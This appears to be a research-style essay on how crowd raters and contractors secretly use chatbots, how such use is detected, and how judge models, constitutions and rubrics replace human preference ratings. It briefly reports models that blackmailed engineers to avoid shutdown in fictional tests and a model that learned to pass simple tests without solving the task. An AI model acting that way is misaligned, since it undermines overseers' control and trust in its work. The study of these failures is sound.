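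| | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Asking people indirectly to use their own words had little effect on the estimate, but asking them directly and adding either obstacle nearly halved it. Only about 80 people did each version, so chance could explain the smaller differences.

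Workers' own accounts were unreliable. The researchers identified 31 people who had very probably used a model, because they finished implausibly fast or pasted in traces of ChatGPT's website, and only 11 of them admitted it. When the researchers directly asked workers not to use AI but did nothing to make using it harder, admitted use fell from 15.8% to 3.0%, while estimated use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The request may have made workers less willing to admit using AI more than it reduced their use.

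The summaries that seemed to come from a model kept more of the keywords that carried essential information (40%, compared with 31% for the others), but they were also much more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27%. Prevention also had drawbacks. Among the summaries that seemed human, those from workers who had received a direct request kept fewer keywords. Disabling copy and paste also removed one of the researchers' best clues. Even in 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues noted that new tools could read images and work without copying and pasting, so these obstacles are probably less effective now.

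### What researchers have noticed since

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed workers using a language model.

The 44% is the share of researchers who had noticed model use, not the share of workers who use models. A researcher who had noticed a single case among thousands of answers counted as much as one who saw it every day. If only 1% of workers used a model and researchers always noticed, a researcher who hired 100 workers would still have a 63% chance of seeing at least one case. People who worry about the problem were also more likely to answer the survey. On the other hand, researchers who never noticed a case may have missed it.

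Velutharambath and colleagues cite another study that comes closer to measuring how many workers use language models. In that study, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used models for open-ended questions. If workers are as reluctant to admit this as they were in the 2023 experiment, the true figure is higher.

Most of the 44 researchers relied on weak evidence of AI use. An AI-like style made 28 suspicious, and 28 mentioned unusually fast work. Seventeen rejected submissions and seven withheld payment, so some may have punished people who simply write fluently or work quickly. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey, which the instructions had not forbidden.

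### Dismissals on OpenAI projects

The reported cases closest to preference rating involve contractors who help train OpenAI's models. In September 2026, Cox reported that several of them had lost their jobs for using AI. The projects can involve more than 10,000 people, and one contractor's impression was that "in a group of thousands there are tons that have been caught."

Some contractors review the work of others and look for signs of AI, such as repetitive words, chatbot-style punctuation and very fast completion. An internal document tells them to judge the overall pattern instead of relying on one clue. It forbids them to use GPTZero or any other detection tool because they "are not reliable." They also can't use AI to write feedback, including Grammarly and machine translation. The document tells them not to explain their suspicions, since that would help people hide their AI use.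 Contractors also post doubtful examples in Slack channels to ask whether they are AI, and one contractor said the answer is usually yes.

Two of Cox's sources worked for Mercor. The company told him that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so, and that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse. The last claim doesn't necessarily contradict the ban on detection tools, which applies to individual reviewers.

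Reviewers who are usually right can still accuse many innocent people. Suppose 100 of 1,000 contractors use AI, and reviewers accuse 80% of them and 5% of the others. Of the 125 people accused, 45, or 36%, will be innocent. The real error rates are unknown. Contractors who never learn the reason for an accusation will find it hard to defend themselves.

### Spam at Scale AI

Scale AI had a similar problem earlier on Bulba Experts, a project to train Google's AI. Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into* summarizes an Inc. magazine investigation based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors sent in large amounts of what the documents call spam, including gibberish, false information and "GPT-generated thought processes".

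Former contractors told Inc. that many spammers got paid anyway, and that some of those Scale AI caught disguised their location and returned. One former manager said Scale AI did no background checks and recalled that it assigned 800 spammers to the manager's team. Scale AI advised supervisors to check submissions with ZeroGPT, the kind of detector that reviewers on OpenAI projects may not use.

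Scale AI called the story inaccurate and said its safeguards removed spam before it reached customers. How much spam reached Google's models is unknown. The accounts also concern written explanations (a "thought process") rather than choices between two answers.

### A copied choice leaves little trace

Contractors on these projects may write answers, choose between them or explain their choices. The Project Lily contractors Cox described both rate and critique answers. A reviewer can examine the style of a written answer or explanation, but a choice is a single click that looks the same whether the rater thought about it or asked a chatbot.

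Reviewers who look for AI writing in raters' explanations may catch the wrong people. One rater might read both answers carefully, choose one, and have a chatbot write up the reasons. That breaks the rules, but the rater still made the choice. Another might let a chatbot choose and then explain the choice in their own words. A reviewer would probably approve that explanation, and the reward model would learn the chatbot's preference, since it normally learns only from choices.

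No known study has measured how often raters copy their choices from a model, and the rates for summaries may not apply to preference ratings. Choosing between two short answers takes so little effort that asking a chatbot saves almost none. Raters have more to gain from asking when the answers are long or technical.

### How suggestions change a judgment

Even people who do the work themselves can move toward a model's judgment once they have seen it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) tested this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* with 410 people on Prolific, who labeled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. The main test used 200 excerpts from discussions in New York City about health and vaccines, and five people labeled each excerpt. Some participants saw no suggestions. Others saw GPT-4's labels as text, as text with a note that they came from AI, or already highlighted.

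Without suggestions, a majority of the five people chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen, compared with 81% to 87% with suggestions, depending on the format. People followed the suggestions even though they knew that they came from AI. The labels also gave a different picture of the conversations. Without suggestions, the majority found only four excerpts in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data, compared with 19 with text suggestions.

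The suggestions did not save time. People took an average of 54 seconds per annotation without them and 66 to 79 seconds with suggestions from GPT-4, though those who saw suggestions also had to answer an extra question about how helpful they were. People who saw suggestions felt more confident than those who didn't, and failed checks of their understanding no more often.

Unlike raters who copy secretly, the participants got their suggestions from the researchers and had no reason to hide that they followed them. A rater who consults a chatbot to finish sooner might save time and follow its suggestions even more closely than the participants did. The participants also labeled themes, whereas raters compare answers, but people can reasonably disagree in both tasks.

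This influence would look like an improvement on some common quality checks. All five people chose 38% of GPT-4's labels when those labels were already highlighted, compared with 8% when they saw no suggestions, so a vendor that measured agreement would see it rise. GPT-4 also appeared to become more accurate. Schroeder and colleagues measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missing and unnecessary labels. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of people who had worked alone and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen its suggestions. Similarly, a developer could conclude that AI feedback matches human ratings without knowing that the raters had consulted a model.

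### Looking for what a model could not supply

A detector of AI writing is no use when a rating contains no writing. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, instead check whether a rater's choices contain information that a model's choices lack. The developer has a model judge the same comparisons and groups them by the model's choice. Within each group, it measures how often a rater makes the same choice as another rater on the same comparison, and subtracts how often their choices match on two different comparisons:

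score = P(match on the same comparison) − P(match on different comparisons)

Suppose that when the model chooses answer A, careful raters also choose A 70% of the time, and two careful raters agree on 70% of these comparisons. Their choices on different comparisons match 58% of the time by chance (0.7² + 0.3²), so a careful rater scores 0.12 (0.70 − 0.58). A rater who copies the model always chooses A and also agrees with a careful rater 70% of the time, so a simple agreement check could not distinguish the two. But the copier's choices also match a careful rater's 70% of the time on different comparisons, so the copier scores zero. A rater who picks at random also scores zero.

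The method can resist every kind of cheating only under strong assumptions. Once the developer knows its own model's choice, a cheater's copied choice must reveal almost nothing more about the right answer or about other cheaters' choices. Zhang and colleagues tested five models and found that this condition generally doesn't hold. Even separate responses from the same model remain correlated.

A weaker assumption did generally hold when the developer and the cheaters used the same model. After accounting for the model's choice, two people's judgments had more in common with each other than a person's had with a model's, or than two sets of the model's responses had with each other. This is enough to expose raters who judge some comparisons properly and copy or guess on the rest, but not raters who form an opinion and then combine it with the model's. Zhang and colleagues consider such strategies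 complex and impractical, but people in the suggestion experiment may have done something similar simply by accepting labels that seemed plausible.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 10,461 comparisons of chatbot answers, each with ratings from two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, picked at random or nearly always gave the most common rating. On average, the method had an 85% chance of scoring a real rater above a simulated cheater, compared with 65% to 70% for four other methods. With some mixtures of cheaters, the other methods did worse than chance, but they could do better when few raters copied a model. Zhang and colleagues treated all the original raters as honest, although some may have used a model too.

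A high score also doesn't show that a rater judged well. A group of hurried raters might always choose the longer answer, while the model ignores length. They would agree with each other on every comparison. If the longer answer is A half the time, their choices on different comparisons would match only half the time, so each of them would score 0.5, far more than the careful rater's 0.12. The score would correctly indicate that they had not copied the model, but a vendor that used it to measure quality would reward them for choosing by length.

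### When copying might help

In these preference data, GPT-4's ratings initially matched people's ratings more closely than two experts' ratings matched each other. A rater who copied GPT-4 could therefore look excellent to a vendor that checks only agreement, and might in fact do excellent work on questions with a right answer. Veselovsky and colleagues cite studies in which models labeled text better than crowd workers or even experts. A rater who uses a model to find possible errors and then checks them could do better than the rater or the model alone.

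A language model's help may improve the ratings if raters are supposed to apply the developer's rules or judge facts. But if the developer wants to know what people prefer, a copied choice gives no evidence of the rater's own preference. Suppose 60% of raters would choose a refusal over a list of ways to punish a pet, but a third of all raters, with the same mix of opinions, copy a model that always chooses the refusal. The refusal's share rises to about 73%, and the difference between the reward model's scores for the two responses grows from 0.41 to 1.01. If the copied model always chose the list instead, the refusal's share would fall to 40% and the reward model would learn the opposite preference.

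A developer that openly uses AI feedback can choose the model, write its instructions and test it. When raters secretly use AI, the developer pays for human judgment without knowing which model they used or what they asked it.

### Do pay and deadlines explain it?

The piece rates and short deadlines that encourage raters to hurry could also encourage them to use a model. A worker on Mechanical Turk who got a summary from ChatGPT in one minute instead of writing it in four would earn $60 an hour instead of $15. But neither of the 2023 studies varied pay or deadlines, so they can't show how much either one affects model use.

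In the Prolific experiment, workers who often used ChatGPT in daily life were about 19 percentage points more likely to use it for the task. Younger workers were also somewhat more likely to use it, by about 7 points for a 40-year difference in age. Some people may use a chatbot for the task because they now use one for everything they write.

There is less evidence on the effect of working conditions. In the survey of researchers, only two of 127 written responses suggested that workers use models less when they have fair pay, meaningful tasks or enough time. Velutharambath and colleagues list the influence of pay and working conditions as a question for future research. A contractor who lost work on an OpenAI project for using AI told Cox, "I just needed a little boost". The contractor also described feeling no joy in the work and no sense of contributing to society, which more money might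 not have changed.

Task difficulty could matter as much as pay. Someone with no medical training who has to judge an answer about chemotherapy might consult a chatbot however well they were paid, and that might improve the rating.

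## How much human rating still counts

Developers openly use models to judge which answer is better, sometimes millions of times, although vendors fire raters who secretly ask a chatbot to do this for them. If models now supply most of the judgments, raters' pay and deadlines may matter less than they did when OpenAI built InstructGPT. Much depends on the task, since software can check whether a program runs but can't determine how warm a chatbot should be.

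### How a model replaces a rater

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a model judged the harmlessness of answers by consulting a short list of written principles, called a constitution. People went on rating helpfulness. Researchers call such judgments AI feedback. For the question about physically disciplining a pet, it could work like this:

1. The model in training writes two answers, one a refusal and the other a list of punishments.
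2. A second model, the judge, receives the question, both answers and a principle, such as "Choose the answer less likely to encourage cruelty."
3. The judge names an answer, or the developer reads off the probability it assigns to each one.
4. The developer swaps the order of the answers, asks again and averages the results.
5. The average goes into the training data where a rater's choice would have gone.

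The rest of the training can stay the same. Suppose the judge gives the refusal an 85% chance of being preferred when it comes first and 65% when it comes second. The average is 75%, so the reward model learns to score the refusal about 1.1 points higher. Without the swap, it could have learned a gap of 1.7 points, partly because the refusal came first.

A judge model isn't paid or employed, so piece rates and threats of dismissal don't affect it. But a single judge applies the same bias to every comparison in the dataset, whereas human raters differ from one another.

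Anthropic has since made its constitution much longer. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the new version is meant to teach the chatbot how to think as well as what to do. In *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how Anthropic uses the 20,000-word document both when Claude learns from examples and during reinforcement learning. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behavior, and they list several Claude models among the contributors. The values in such a document come mostly from a few named people at the company, whose working conditions are very different from a rater's.

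### Teaching a model the reasons

A developer can also train a model on texts that state and explain the values it is meant to have, without asking anyone to choose between answers. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). Earlier research had put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down.

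In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues trained one model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and its own misconduct on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on documents about the constitution also helped, as did training on stories in which AI systems behave well. When the researchers instead trained a model on situations resembling the test, it did better on the test but no better in separate audits.

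This is the best evidence that explanations can replace some ratings. It also raises a doubt about ratings, because a model that learns from thousands of judgments on similar cases might not apply the lesson elsewhere. But blackmail is easy to judge, since almost everyone agrees that a chatbot shouldn't do it. The experiments provide much less evidence about how long an answer should be or when sympathy becomes flattery, and a hurried rater's habits seem most likely to matter for these choices.

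### Answers that software can check

Training in mathematics and programming depends least on human raters. Software can score a model by comparing its final answer with the known solution or by running its program against a set of tests. No rater's mood or deadline affects the score. However, somebody still has to write the tests, and the model in Wen and colleagues' experiment learned to pass simple ones without solving the whole problem.

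Josh Dzieza's feature on Mercor's workers, in 凤凰网's translation, reports that chatbots trained on people's ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable for much real work. Programming was the exception, because a model could try, fail and try again until the code ran. No similar test exists for whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is any good, so AI companies have spent billions of dollars paying professionals to create one.

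### How many people are still involved

These professionals are one reason to doubt that human judgment is disappearing. Cox found that OpenAI's contractor projects could include more than 10,000 people in 2026, about 250 times the roughly 40 who worked on InstructGPT. In Cox's report on OpenAI's Project Lily, Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

Headcounts can overstate or understate how much human rating still counts. Many of the 10,000 may write examples, rubrics or difficult questions instead of comparing answers, some only review other contractors' work, and some may work for just a few days. But OpenAI would be unlikely to pay that many people if models could do all their work. Mercor, which sells its experts' judgment and so has an interest in promoting it, told Cox that this judgment is "essential to the ongoing advancement of AI".

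Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, and the jobs they described show how the work has changed. Some write rubrics, some grade them, and others use them to judge a chatbot's answers, write an ideal answer or spell out the reasoning that leads to it. In what Mercor calls "world-building", one team invents a company and fills it with a hundred or more documents so that another team can set tasks there that the model will fail. Vendors advertise for chefs, police sergeants and private detectives, and one advertised for an expert on the humor of North American adolescents.

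### How a rubric multiplies one person's judgment

Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026) likens writing rubrics to designing a bar exam, because developers use rubrics both to teach models and to grade them. A rubric sets the standard for every answer a model gives to a request, whereas a comparison records one opinion about two answers.

In a made-up example, a veterinarian writes a rubric for the request "My dog growls at my toddler. What should I do?" The table shows how a judge model would score two answers.

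| Criterion | Points | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the dog and the child apart for now | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Have a vet check the dog for pain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Don't hit the dog | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Acknowledge the parent's worry | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 9 | 7 |

During training, the model might answer this request 16 times on each of 20 occasions. The judge would make 1,280 yes-or-no decisions using four lines that the veterinarian wrote once. Reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring answers more likely, and no person has to read any of them.

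If the veterinarian is short of time and forgets to include pain in the rubric, the first answer gets 6 points out of 7 and the second gets all 7, so their order reverses. The omission affects all 320 answers, and the model earns no points for mentioning pain. Such gaps might partly cancel out if each rubric's writer forgot something different, but a shared deadline or thin instructions could make many writers leave out the same kind of thing.

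Workers in a hurry would probably favor criteria that are quick to write and easy to check. Writing "mentions a vet" takes a few seconds, while explaining when reassurance becomes irresponsible could take an hour. Sample rubrics in the instructions may have a similar effect, since the workers in Parmar and colleagues' study often copied patterns in the examples they saw. These are guesses, because neither Parmar and colleagues nor Dzieza measured how time or instructions affect rubrics.

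Workers at this stage do face short deadlines. One retail expert had to write tasks that current models fail, and the time she was allowed for each fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. She switched off the monitoring software and asked chatbots how to make her task harder for them. Katya, the writer who took several Mercor jobs, later joined a project nearly identical to her first, except that she also had to make the model fail in the same amount of time. Some workers grade other people's rubrics, which may catch obvious gaps, but a checker with the same instructions could easily miss what the writer missed.

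A judge model may also fail to apply the rubric. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) measured how well a judge's scores on the written criteria explained its overall verdict, and found that many judges departed from their rubric. The model being trained might therefore not learn a careful veterinarian's standards.

### Comparing people, models and both

Liu, Zeng and colleagues at Skywork AI compared human and model labels directly in *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). The company had collected 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and wanted to know which of the recorded choices to trust.

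In the first stage, people checked a small set of pairs and judge models labeled a larger one. Before each judgment, the researchers showed the models similar pairs that people had already labeled. They then trained a reward model on the judges' labels and tested it against the human labels. For each pair it got wrong, they found up to eight similar pairs and had the judges label those next. After eight rounds they had about a million pairs. In the second stage, reward models and judge models sorted through the remaining tens of millions without human help.

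The final reward models learned from 26 million pairs. At most about 4% of these can have come from the stage that involved people, and people checked only some of those. The 8-billion-parameter model beat all earlier open reward models, including some several times its size, on seven benchmarks.

To see what people contributed, the researchers repeated the first round with different kinds of checking. When models alone filtered the new pairs, the reward model's average score rose by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. With human checking, it rose by 2.3 points. However, the paper describes this condition once as human checking and once as human and model checking together, so people may not account for the whole gain. Showing the judge models similar pairs that people had labeled raised the score by 0.9 points compared with not showing them.

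In a second experiment, the human advantage depended on how people worked. The same raters checked three similar sets of pairs. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, the score rose from 71.0 to 71.4. When they also had model-written notes on each pair, including what a good answer would need, it reached 72.1. With the full procedure, which added detailed rules and outside tools, it reached 74.2. The three sets differed by up to 0.6 points before checking, so the first gain could be due to chance, but the last is too large for that.

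Under the full procedure, raters could use search engines, leading chatbots and specialized models for mathematics or code. They had to check facts with a search engine, and they told a model to run any code and verify the result. They could not leave the whole decision to a model and remained responsible for the final choice. Liu, Zeng and colleagues still call this human annotation, although contractors on OpenAI's projects could lose their jobs for doing something similar.

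This result bears on the dispute about working conditions because looking things up takes time. Raters who did so added a lot, while those who glanced at two answers and picked one added almost nothing. But the experiment didn't vary the time limit, and the raters with tools also had stricter rules, so the tools may not account for the whole difference. The researchers measured success on benchmarks for reward models, several of which test factual and logical correctness. Searching the web may help much less with judging tone.

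In an early version of the project, checking preference pairs helped more than adding unchecked ones. Adding 12 million unchecked pairs brought no improvement over the researchers' small starting dataset. About 290,000 checked pairs, 1.8% of the total at that point, were enough to train a model that beat the best earlier open model.

### Whose judgment the judge model has

Most judge models are chatbots whose developers trained them partly on earlier human ratings, so they can inherit the raters' standards. If hurried raters in 2023 rewarded confident answers, a judge trained on their choices could still be rewarding confidence in 2026. Judges also depend on the people who check them. Google's Chrome for Developers guide, *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)*, tells developers to keep refining a judge's instructions until its verdicts consistently match those of humans. The people who supply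 the human verdicts therefore influence everything the judge scores.

Google warned about judge models in October 2026. According to *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026), the company's guidance lists preferences for longer answers, polished formatting and answers from related models, as well as verdicts that change when the answers switch places. The guidance recommends asking the same judge repeatedly, comparing its verdicts with those of human experts, and using at least two different models.

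The guidance also warns that a lenient judge can look accurate. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias* reports that 14 models recognized more than 96% of correct outputs but caught fewer than 25% of wrong ones. If 90% of a test set is correct, a judge that recognizes 96% of the correct outputs but misses 75% of the wrong ones is still right 89% of the time. Its Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.25.

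Recent tests suggest that some of the best-known biases are shrinking or differ between models. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments and found very little preference for length, but a severe order bias in two judges that companies were already using. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* found that three of five judges preferred longer answers, one preferred shorter ones and one was almost neutral. All five showed some style bias, mostly favoring headings and bullet points over plain prose. If judges simply inherited raters' preference for length, they should all lean the same way, so differences in their training probably matter too.

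Adding more LLM judges helps less than it seems to. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that repeated votes add little when the errors are correlated, and *When LLM judges agree, should we believe them?* (Podkopaev, 2026) recommends giving less weight to judges whose verdicts are very similar. By the survey formula that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk applied to raters, nine judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth less than two independent ones. Human raters who share a deadline also make correlated errors, but a developer can at least find raters who don't share it.

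### Tone, advice and disputed values

Human judgment is hardest to replace where there is no agreed answer to check against. A chatbot's help with a tax calculation can be right or wrong, but the way it comforts someone after a divorce can be too cold for one person and too familiar for another. A judge model can at best predict how people would react.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Russell, 2026) describes how MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for schools, uses judge models to check its products' messages for problems with safety, tone and teaching value. At first, only 0.6% of the judges' warnings were correct. The company then softened the rubrics, chose a suitable model for each task, and counted a failure only if repeated runs all agreed. After that, 49% of the warnings were correct. The judges also caught every case in a synthetic set of the worst failures.

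Because the company made all three changes, the improvement can't be credited to the rubrics alone. It still shows how much automatic verdicts on such matters can differ from what people consider a problem, and analysts had to examine the warnings to discover the difference. Catching the worst failures doesn't prove that the softer rubrics would also catch a slightly condescending reply to a child.

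More accurate AI judges would solve only part of the problem for disputed moral and political questions. A model can apply a developer's constitution, but it can only estimate what the public thinks. If the public is supposed to decide, as Coyne recommends for political controversies, people need to vote themselves rather than have a model predict their votes.

### What the companies don't disclose

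OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to publish what share of their current preference data comes from people, judge models or rubrics. Anthropic says its constitution plays a crucial role, but that doesn't show how much human ratings also contribute. OpenAI's 10,000 contractors could account for a large or a tiny part of ChatGPT's training.

To judge how much human ratings still count, an outsider would need to know the share of data from each source, how much weight each source carries in the final score, and how that weight varies by subject. Human ratings could make up 1% of the total but nearly all of the feedback on emotional conversations. The order of the steps also matters, because if a developer first uses a few thousand human ratings to choose and adjust the judge that labels everything else, a mistake those raters share can spread through the whole dataset.
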